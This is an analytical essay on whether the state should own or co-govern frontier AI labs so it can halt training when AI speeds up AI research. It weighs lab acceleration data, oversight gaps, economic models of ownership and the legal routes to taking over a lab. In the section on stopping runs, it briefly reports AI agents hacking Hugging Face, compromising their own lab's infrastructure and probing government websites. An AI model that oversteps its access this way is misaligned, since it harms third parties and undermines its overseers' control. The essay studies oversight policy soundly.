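# Should governments own or co-govern frontier AI labs so that those who see AI speeding up can also stop it?

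## Who has the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and who can order a stop?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies now use their own models for a good part of the research that produces the next ones. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Outsiders find it hard to judge how close the labs are to RSI because the relevant records are kept on company servers. Those records are the acceleration evidence, meaning information that shows how far AI systems are speeding up the research behind their successors. Stopping power is the legal and practical ability to halt a training run, an internal use or a release. Only governments could hold this power on the public's behalf,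 and they see little of the acceleration evidence.

Some people conclude that the state should own the labs or help to run them. The strongest version is nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. In a joint project, companies and government would run one national or allied AI programme together. A government could also appoint a state director to a company's board, or hold a golden share, which lets it veto named decisions whatever its financial stake. Soft nationalization means growing state control through rules, contracts and pressure, without ownership. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which usually lies with whoever is informed. Under any of these arrangements, an official who has the right to sign a shutdown order (a binding government order to halt a model or an activity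 at once) but knows only what the lab chooses to tell her has formal authority but little real authority.

### What the labs measure about themselves

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index and claimed that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to grade the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3, which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes as AI doing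 large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

The share of work that Claude leads is hard to convert into a speed. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 60%, it would go 2.5 times as fast. Neither figure is a forecast, since Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, while supervision and waiting for chips still take time. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its own models did the grading, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the exercise.

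OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, uses different measures, largely of activity. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. Another sign was a fall in posts to the internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

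OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, using an AI classifier to judge sessions with a known outcome. According to its second *Research acceleration* report, of 18 November, estimated success without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents managing 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

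Part of that rise may have nothing to do with better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its researchers had changed which tasks they hand over. The same article reports that researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. These accounts are weak evidence because they come from a handful of people recalling who thought of what. But they may matter more than the percentages, since they concern the part of research that humans were supposed to keep longest.

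More activity need not mean faster progress, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions. Agent time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, but the improvement in the models looks far smaller. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores on one scale, and OpenAI keeps an internal version. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, though the two figures cover different periods. The effect of this autumn's agents may show up only in models that OpenAI has yet to finish.

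### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the labs. The nearest thing to a test of that argument is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free model use.

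METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that they attributed most of it to AI. In a Slack poll, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure is probably so much higher than 1.9 both because personal output converts poorly into progress for the lab as a whole and because staff overestimate their own productivity.

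The 1.9 figure depends on models that the public had never seen. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October and was using them internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that very hard to argue. He also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So an official who relied on public information could have reasoned carefully and correctly and still been wrong about the most important trend in the industry.

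METR saw the evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions relied on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also conceded that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the pace. The roadmap argument is a decent reason not to publish the material, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a government in confidence, at least if the government can keep it secret.

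Timing is a separate problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after that date. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. On 9 November, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model, taken by itself, did not meet the threshold, though it called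 the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much judgement goes into declaring a threshold met, and in both cases Anthropic's own staff made that judgement.

### What the federal government gets to see

The US government's main technical office for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, by agreement with the labs. In August 2024, when the office was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after public release. Under an executive order of June 2026, labs can also choose whether to give the government 30 days of access before a release.

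Both arrangements are timed around a model's release. A model that a lab keeps for its own researchers has no release date to count back from, and the models behind METR's finding were of this kind. A lab may volunteer such a model anyway, but neither arrangement requires it to.

President Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the companies pledged outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave. Nothing in that description excludes models used only internally, so the accord could cover those too. But signing was voluntary, the text seems to have no legal force, and Trump presents it as the industry regulating itself. Outside reviewers could also report their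 findings to the companies without informing the government.

Better access to models would still not show whether AI is speeding up a lab's research. With a complete copy of an internal model, CAISI's testers could find out what it can do, but not how many copies the lab runs on research, which experiments those copies chose, or whether the lab's progress had doubled. METR needed benchmark histories, staff interviews and 11 weeks for that. The federal arrangements of 2026 mostly concern access to models rather than access to evidence of acceleration.

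### Who can order a stop

The labs can order a stop, and OpenAI did so in 2026. In July it found that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service it used to run training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on the model to more secure environments.

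OpenAI reported that the number of processors allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the analysed capacity, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A stop that applies to one model therefore slows that model but may do very little to slow research overall.

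Other pauses followed. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. All of these pauses began with a security failure or a worry about hacking ability, not a reading on an acceleration index. In each case, company managers chose the pause's scope and the conditions for ending it.

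On the government side, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. His post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), tasks the Force with coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead while protecting the public. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to deliver a study of risks, standards and the federal role. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter also has them examine whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would not cover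 a jump in research speed.

The Force can coordinate, ask questions and recommend, but nothing announced so far lets it order a lab to stop anything, or even to answer its questions. Ferguson runs an agency that can demand documents in an investigation, and older laws on exports or emergencies might cover part of a lab's business, but neither gives the government a standing power over training runs. Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorized the plan, and she seems right where the power to stop a lab is concerned. New legislation looks unlikely while Trump holds to his position. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation in September, the president rejected new rules and dismissed the fears about AI as a hoax.

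### Day 0: an invented example

In this made-up case, an American frontier lab keeps an index like Anthropic's. Last quarter, its model led 26% of the research. On day 0, the staff who compile the index learn that the new figure is 60%. The lab's next large training run is due to start on day 14.

The table traces how news that AI is speeding up AI research would travel under the federal arrangements of late 2026. The later dates are based on actual delays. Anthropic and OpenAI each published monthly figures 17 or 18 days after the month ended, and METR's review of the July models took 113 days to appear.

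| Day | Who learns of the jump | How | Can they halt the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Index staff, heads of research and safety | They produce or receive the figure | The head of research can delay it, unless overruled |
| 1–7 | Chief executive, then the board | Internal briefing | Yes |
| 1–7 | An outside evaluator working inside the lab, if there is one | Access to internal records | No, but the evaluator can object |
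| 14 | Nobody new | The run starts | |
| About 18 | The public, the Super Intelligence Force and Congress | The lab decides to publish | No |
| About 113 | Readers of an outside assessment | A report with redactions | No |
| Up to 30 days before a release, if any | CAISI | The lab volunteers the finished model | No |

Someone at the lab could call Clayton on day 1. Clayton could then ask the chief executive to delay the run, and the president could press harder for the same delay. The chief executive could still refuse, and the run would go ahead.

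The 60% is also ambiguous. The agents may really have taken over much more of the research, but the staff may instead have started handing over easier work, or a new version of the model may be grading its own contribution more generously. Telling these apart requires going through the records behind the index, and judging by METR's 11 weeks, nobody is likely to finish that by day 14.

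## Why might only ownership join evidence and authority?

On day 1 of that invented case, the official who hears about the 60% can only ask for a delay, while the managers who could order one answer to the company's owners. The case for state ownership is that better reporting rules would never close this gap. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research sits inside the lab. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it in their work but couldn't fully write it down, and it goes out of date within months.
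2. The lab gains by delaying disclosure.
3. No rule can list in advance everything that a lab ought to report.
4. When the evidence turns bad, the state may have only days to order a stop.
5. Therefore whoever holds the power to stop must own the lab or sit inside it.

Facts about the labs bear on the first two premises. The third is a general claim about rules, which economists in this field mostly assume, and the fourth is a guess about how a crisis would unfold.

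### How well the premises hold up

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, gives some support to the claim about tacit knowledge. According to the essay, labs have no settled recipe for a good model. Experiments sometimes work for reasons nobody can explain, and a training run can disappoint so badly that staff have to dissect it to learn why. The essay also says that a handful of researchers hold the knowledge that keeps a lab at the frontier, and that the lead passes between labs within weeks. This is one insider's account, and it concerns how to build models, not how much AI speeds up that work. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup without owning any of the company, so outsiders can use much of the evidence once they have access. The knowledge of how to interpret that evidence probably stays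 tacit, as with the ambiguous 60%.

The claim that labs gain from delay seems partly right. The redactions in METR's report support it, but Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to publish acceleration figures, and a company selling shares can profit from showing investors how fast it moves. Labs probably benefit from selective disclosure, in which they release the headline number but withhold the details that would let someone check it.

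A list of reportable items will almost certainly have gaps. Someone drafting a reporting rule in early 2025 would probably not have thought to ask what share of research a model "leads". A general duty to report anything important would avoid that problem, but the lab would then decide what counts as important before anyone outside knew there was anything to decide.

There is no precedent for needing a stop within days, since the pauses of 2026 had other causes. At the pace METR measured, a delay of a few weeks would rarely matter much. A delay of days would matter if research sped up many times over with few humans involved. Nobody has seen that happen, so preparing to stop within days is a sensible precaution.

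The four premises support the conclusion only if owning a lab, or sitting on its board, brings knowledge of what happens there. Economists have done much more to explain why owners have power than why they would have this knowledge.

### What an owner can decide

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that contracts have gaps. A contract can give someone specific rights over a machine or a company. They define ownership as holding the residual rights of control, which cover everything the contract doesn't mention. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. If news then arrives that would make another print run profitable, and the contract has no provision for one, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

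Hart (2003) argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* that if a contract could cover every eventuality, the state could get any behaviour it wanted from a private firm by specifying it in the contract, and buying the firm would add nothing. This holds even if the firm knows things that the state doesn't. So the case for owning a lab depends heavily on the claim that rules have gaps, and the lab's secrecy alone would not be enough to justify ownership.

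Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled how those gaps affect the people who run a public service, with prisons as the main application. A manager can put effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)* without breaking the contract. The manager can also put effort *i* into finding ways to improve quality, which is worth *β(i)* to the public after the extra cost. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1.

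Society as a whole does best when *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i* is as large as possible. Effort should therefore continue until the last unit only just pays for itself. With a prime mark for the gain from one more unit, the conditions are:

*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*

A private owner needs nobody's permission to cut costs and keeps the whole saving, while the public bears the loss of quality. An improvement earns the owner nothing until the government agrees to pay for it, and the model has the two sides split that gain equally. The owner therefore maximizes *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*, which gives:

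*c′(e) = 1* and *½β′(i) = 1*

The harm, *b′*, has dropped out. Since each further unit of effort saves less than the one before, the owner cuts more than society would want. The owner also does too little to improve quality, because half the benefit goes to someone else.

A manager employed by the state needs approval for both kinds of idea. The government counts the harm when it bargains over a cost cut, so *b′* comes back in. But the manager now has to share the gains from everything, and the government can carry out part of any idea with a replacement. If *λ* is the fraction of an idea's value that requires this particular manager, the conditions become:

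*(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1* and *(λ/2)β′(i) = 1*

Since *λ* cannot exceed 1, the public manager gets at most half the value of a good idea, so he puts too little effort into both kinds. He puts as much effort into quality improvements as the private owner does only if nobody could replace him.

### Safety as the quality term

In a frontier lab, "cost" would include time. A lab might shorten the safety tests it runs before letting researchers use a new model, or assign fewer people to read its agents' logs. Either change could comply with every rule and still raise the risk for everybody else, which is *b(e)*. An example of *β(i)* would be a better method for catching agents that evade their controls.

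Some invented numbers show how much depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that *c(e) = 20√e* and *β(i) = 20√i*, and that every dollar saved costs the public 75 cents in safety. (Hart and colleagues have harm rise at least in proportion to effort; tying it to the savings keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Arrangement | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving safety | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
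| Best possible | 6.25 | 100 | 106 |
| Private owner | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| State, irreplaceable manager (*λ* = 1) | 1.6 | 25 | 80 |
| State, half-replaceable manager (*λ* = 0.5) | 0.4 | 6.25 | 46 |

State ownership does better here unless *λ* falls below about 0.25. If each dollar saved does only 25 cents of damage to public safety, the private owner produces a net gain of 125, while the state produces at most 117, even with an irreplaceable manager. The theory therefore favours state ownership only where corner-cutting does a lot of damage that no contract can rule out.

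Frontier labs may be such a case. The model assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, but a lab that skips a test to gain three weeks could easily do more damage than that. Competition corrects private owners when buyers can judge quality and go elsewhere, as Hart and colleagues expect parents to do with schools. But a lab's customers don't see how it runs its internal research, and much of the risk falls on people who aren't customers.

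Given the scarcity of talent that jhallard describes, researchers whom nobody can replace would keep their bargaining power as state employees, so *λ* would be close to 1 and their incentives would suffer less. But they can also leave, which the manager in the model doesn't do. In the essay's invented scenario, government pressure on one lab leads to shorter working days, then a few senior people leave, and finally the state takes control of a company that has fallen behind. The state would then own records of last year's frontier while the acceleration happened elsewhere.

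A bigger worry is the basic model's assumption that the government cares only about the welfare of the rest of society. An official who mainly wants her country to stay ahead may approve the same shortcuts as a private owner would. In that case *b′* drops out again, and state ownership loses its only advantage in the model.

Hart and colleagues also sort other services by how much a contract can cover. They favour private suppliers for weapons, because the buyer can specify the required performance and innovation matters a great deal. For foreign policy they favour government employees, because nobody can write down in advance what the government will want when another country changes course, and a private State Department could charge for every new instruction. A frontier lab's work includes some of each. Its finished model resembles a weapon because a buyer can test much of what it does,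 but the decision to halt research after a surprising result is much more like foreign policy, and a private lab could demand payment for agreeing to it.

Their remarks on nuclear weapons come closest to the problem of stopping a run. A government that suspects one of its own generals of treason can dismiss him early. If a private company held the weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. In the invented case, the jump from 26% to 60% violates nothing, so a government that could act only on violations would have no grounds to halt the run, whereas an owner could halt it without such grounds.

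### When the owner does not know

All of this depends on the 1997 model's assumption that the government sees everything the manager sees, including the effort, the savings and the harm, but can't prove any of it in court. That assumption is fairly harmless for prisons but much less so for AI, because the whole difficulty with acceleration evidence is that the state doesn't see what the lab sees.

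*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) instead assumes that people begin without knowing how their options would turn out. Applied to a nationalized lab, the model has an official with formal authority and a staff who work for her. They face several options, such as starting the training run, delaying it, or running a smaller version under closer watch. Some of these would be very bad, but nobody can tell which without investigating. The official learns how each would turn out with probability *E*, and the staff learn it with probability *e* (which earlier stood for effort).

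If the owner knows how the options compare, she picks the one she likes best. If only the staff know, they propose their favourite and she accepts it, because it is still worth something to her and a blind choice could be much worse. The staff then have real authority, although she could overrule them. If nobody knows, nothing goes ahead.

| | *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
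| The owner's knowledge decides: *E* | 10% | 50% |
| The staff's knowledge decides: *(1 − E)e* | 81% | 30% |
| Nobody knows: *(1 − E)(1 − e)* | 9% | 20% |

The left-hand column is a reasonable guess at the first months after a takeover, when the government owns the lab but the staff still settle about four cases in five. The right to decide changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and want different things. With *E* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.9, both are informed in 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9). So if a government bought the lab and nobody's knowledge changed, at least 91% of decisions would be the same as before.

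Whether the owner should want to move to the right-hand column depends on how far the staff share her aims. Let *α* be the fraction of her best outcome that she gets when the staff have their way. Leaving aside the effort of informing herself, she can expect to get a fraction *E + (1 − E)eα* of that outcome. At *α* = 0.5, this is 51% in the left-hand column and 65% in the right-hand one, so she gains by knowing more. At *α* = 0.9, it is 83% and 77%, so she does better by leaving the staff alone. The two columns give her the same result when *α* is about 0.78.

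### Why closer monitoring can backfire

A better-informed owner could end up worse off because *e* depends on *E*. Finding out what an index of 60% means takes the staff a lot of work, and they benefit only if their conclusion is adopted. That happens when the owner is uninformed, which has probability 1 − *E*. Under Aghion and Tirole's condition, the staff investigate until the marginal disutility of effort equals (1 − *E*) times their benefit from getting their way. When *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, that reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5 of the benefit, a drop of 44%. How far *e* then falls depends on how hard the investigation is, and the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the table is only an illustration.

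The 20% of cases in which nobody knows may also be worse for an AI lab than for the organization in the model, which does nothing in those cases. A lab with a run scheduled for day 14 would probably go ahead with it.

Closer monitoring doesn't always have this effect. When everybody knows in advance what the wrong act is, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better. The same would be true of a lab that hid its index figures or started a forbidden run. But a rule could list these cases, and a state that could list them would have much less need to own the lab. Ownership matters most when nobody foresaw the question, which is also when the state relies on the staff's initiative.

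Urgency also weakens an owner's oversight. In a version of the model where the owner investigates only after the staff make a proposal, a shorter deadline leads her to check less and approve sooner. So if a stop has to come within days, an owner who starts learning on day 1 will tend to approve the staff's plan with little checking. Overload has the same effect, because an official with several labs and a department to run will have little time for any of them.

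Formal authority can even lead staff to withhold information. Aghion and Tirole ask when staff would volunteer something that makes it easier for the owner to investigate. Staff under her authority gain from this only if her favourite option gives them a larger fraction of their own best outcome than *e*. At *e* = 0.9 that means more than 90%, so well-informed staff with somewhat different aims keep quiet. An independent lab has less to fear, since nobody can use the information to overrule it. In the basic model it always gains from a better-informed government, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in richer models. This may be part of why labs now publish as much as they do. The same reasoning implies that labs would withhold information from a regulator that could order shutdowns, just as staff would from an owner.

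### Does ownership bring knowledge?

None of this would matter much if buying a lab also raised *E*. Grossman and Hart assume that it doesn't, because any audit a company can have done of its subsidiary could also be done if the subsidiary were a separate firm. A footnote allows an exception where the right to audit is itself a residual right, which belongs to the owner. The exception fits frontier labs fairly well, because an outsider can't ask for records she doesn't know exist. Schmidt (1996), in *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization*, takes the opposite view, that different owners end up with different inside information about a firm. Aghion and Tirole remark that an earlier version posits this link without formally establishing it. More recently, Schmitz argues in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* that when the two sides know different things, ownership matters even where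 incentive contracts are feasible. But his argument is about the effects of unequal knowledge, and it doesn't show that buying a lab would remove the inequality.

An ignorant owner can still withhold approval until the staff show her the evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe an owner who would be harmed by some option and approves a proposal only after the staff give her information that rules that option out. The official could do the same with the day-14 run. This works only for evidence she can verify. She can verify logs and benchmark histories if she employs people who can read them, but she can't verify a researcher's sense that the agents have become better at choosing experiments.

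The state could hold the right to withhold approval without owning the lab. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can count as an incomplete contract, and that the right to use an asset may matter more than title to it. On that reading, a law could give the state two residual rights, to inspect anything and to halt anything, and leave the rest with the lab. These models don't show that only ownership can join evidence and authority, though such a law might still fail in practice.

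Full ownership would also give the state far more than those two rights. Grossman and Hart note that an owner can't commit to intervening selectively, because residual rights are by definition the ones nobody could specify beforehand. A government that bought a lab and promised to interfere only for safety could not make that promise binding. *Privatization, Information, and Incentives* similarly argues that public ownership makes it easier to intervene, while a promise not to intervene is more credible under private production, which can improve incentives. Mixed ownership might soften this trade-off. In *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts*, Schmitz (2001) finds that joint ownership can be the best arrangement in a model of this kind, because it reduces the drawbacks of full public and full private ownership.

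In theory, ownership adds the right to open any record and to stop a run without proving a breach. A government that bought the lab on day 1 would have that right the same evening. To use it well by day 14, the government would need people who already understood the records behind the 60%, and at that point nearly all of them would be the lab's own staff.

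## What would full government ownership give the state?

Few people who call for state ownership of frontier labs do so mainly to gain the right to inspect records and halt training runs, and some of their reasons don't require the state to control the labs.

### Who wants the state to own the labs

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, comes closest to making the argument from hidden evidence. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he complains that the public can't see into the labs and so can't tell whether they are building an extinction machine or merely committing fraud. Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that nationalization is a question of sovereignty and that the owners should get nothing.

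Charles Jennings, an AI strategist, had a similar worry but has since moved away from ownership. As Max Ufberg recounts in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Jennings proposed in 2023 that the US nationalize key parts of AI under a "Humane AI Commission". He loosely modeled it on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled much of American nuclear power in its early days. Jennings now prefers something like drug regulation, in which companies keep their models and profits but must convince a panel of experts before releasing the most powerful models. That approach would not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

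The atomic model also fits badly because the commission of the 1940s took over plants that the government had already paid for, while an AI commission would have to buy out private shareholders. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the analogy between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly, though he sees some use for the institutions that survive from the Manhattan Project.

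The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the state should take over the labs only if investors abandon them. They would split each failed company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres as utilities. Schneier and Sanders want open models, properly licensed training data and no advertising. They also want the public to limit training according to its costs and benefits, which would amount to a power to stop it. But they call artificial general intelligence a fanciful goal, so fear of runaway acceleration plays little part in their case.

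Other arguments are mainly about money. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from lost jobs and the danger that an investment bubble will burst. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax that companies would pay in shares. His proposal is also about control, because the shares would come with votes and board seats, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026).

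The argument for sharing the gains from AI is separate from the argument for being able to stop it. Suppose the government received half of every lab's profits but no votes. That would go a long way towards sharing the gains, but it wouldn't address Ackerman's complaint, because the government couldn't tell from its dividends how much of the research a model is doing. A state also doesn't need the profits to have the power to stop a lab. They might even discourage it from using that power, because a treasury that depended on a lab's revenue would lose money every time it ordered a halt.

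### How the state could take a lab

Congress could pass an act transferring a lab's shares or assets to the government. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which courts usually measure by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would have to pay for a lab's training methods as well as its buildings. Courts also generally ignore any change in value caused by the government's plan to take the property. A president therefore couldn't count on buying a lab cheaply by threatening it until its shares fell, although lawyers could argue for years about how much of the fall the threats had caused.

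Ordering a stop would cost the state far less than buying the lab. A rule can sometimes burden property so heavily that the government owes compensation even if it takes nothing. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned overview, explains that courts decide this with the *Penn Central* test, which weighs the economic damage, the interference with investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. A permanent ban on training might well require payment, but a pause of a few weeks probably wouldn't, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

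Ackerman favors using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, the Act lets the president designate "critical and strategic" goods for which businesses must accept the government's contracts. This gives the government's orders priority but doesn't give it ownership of the company. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

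The Act is also poorly suited to stopping work, because its purpose is to get things made. jhallard notes that it's unclear whether the government can use it even to demand a product that doesn't exist yet. A president could try to use the Act's separate power over materials and facilities to assign a lab's chips to other work before a training run begins. No court seems to have ruled on such a use. The Act has been more useful for obtaining evidence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to require developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters.

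On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him that power. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered a similar power in 1947 and decided against it. A president who seized a lab by executive order today would probably lose in court too, unless Congress had authorized the seizure first.

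Still, the ruling came 55 days after the seizure. A president who only wanted to prevent one training run might succeed before losing in court. Sawyer had also asked the steel companies' presidents to stay on and manage the mills for the United States, so formal authority changed hands while real authority stayed with them.

Congress is a long way from authorizing nationalization. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and reads it as an early sign of contingency planning. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, seems to include the same phrase among the options the Department of Energy would have to develop. Developing that option would not give the government the power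 to carry it out.

### What it would cost

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 set the first public market price for a dedicated frontier lab. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that day's close at about $1.3 trillion on outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The higher figure is the better guide to the cost of buying the whole company, because the buyer would have to settle those rights too. OpenAI has no market price, but it is reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own because it is a division of Alphabet, and the state would have to carve it out or buy the parent.

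The federal government spent roughly $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025, which gives these comparisons:

| Purchase | Price | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outstanding shares only | $1.3 trillion | 19% |
| Anthropic, fully diluted | $1.8 trillion | 26% |
| Anthropic, fully diluted, and OpenAI | $3.05 trillion | 44% |
| Anthropic, fully diluted, after an invented 80% fall | $0.36 trillion | 5% |

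The purchase price wouldn't itself be a loss, because the state would get a valuable company in return. But if it borrowed $1.8 trillion at 4%, the interest would be $72 billion a year, more than a third of the $200 billion research and development portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Revenue is growing so fast that this comparison may soon be out of date, but for the first few years taxpayers would almost certainly have to cover a shortfall in exchange for control.

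A state that bought a lab might also end up paying for its lawsuits, because a company keeps its legal liabilities when its shares change hands. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, claims in Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) that the labs have started talking about government intervention in order to shift these liabilities, for example over copyright. Karp sells software to governments and is hardly neutral.

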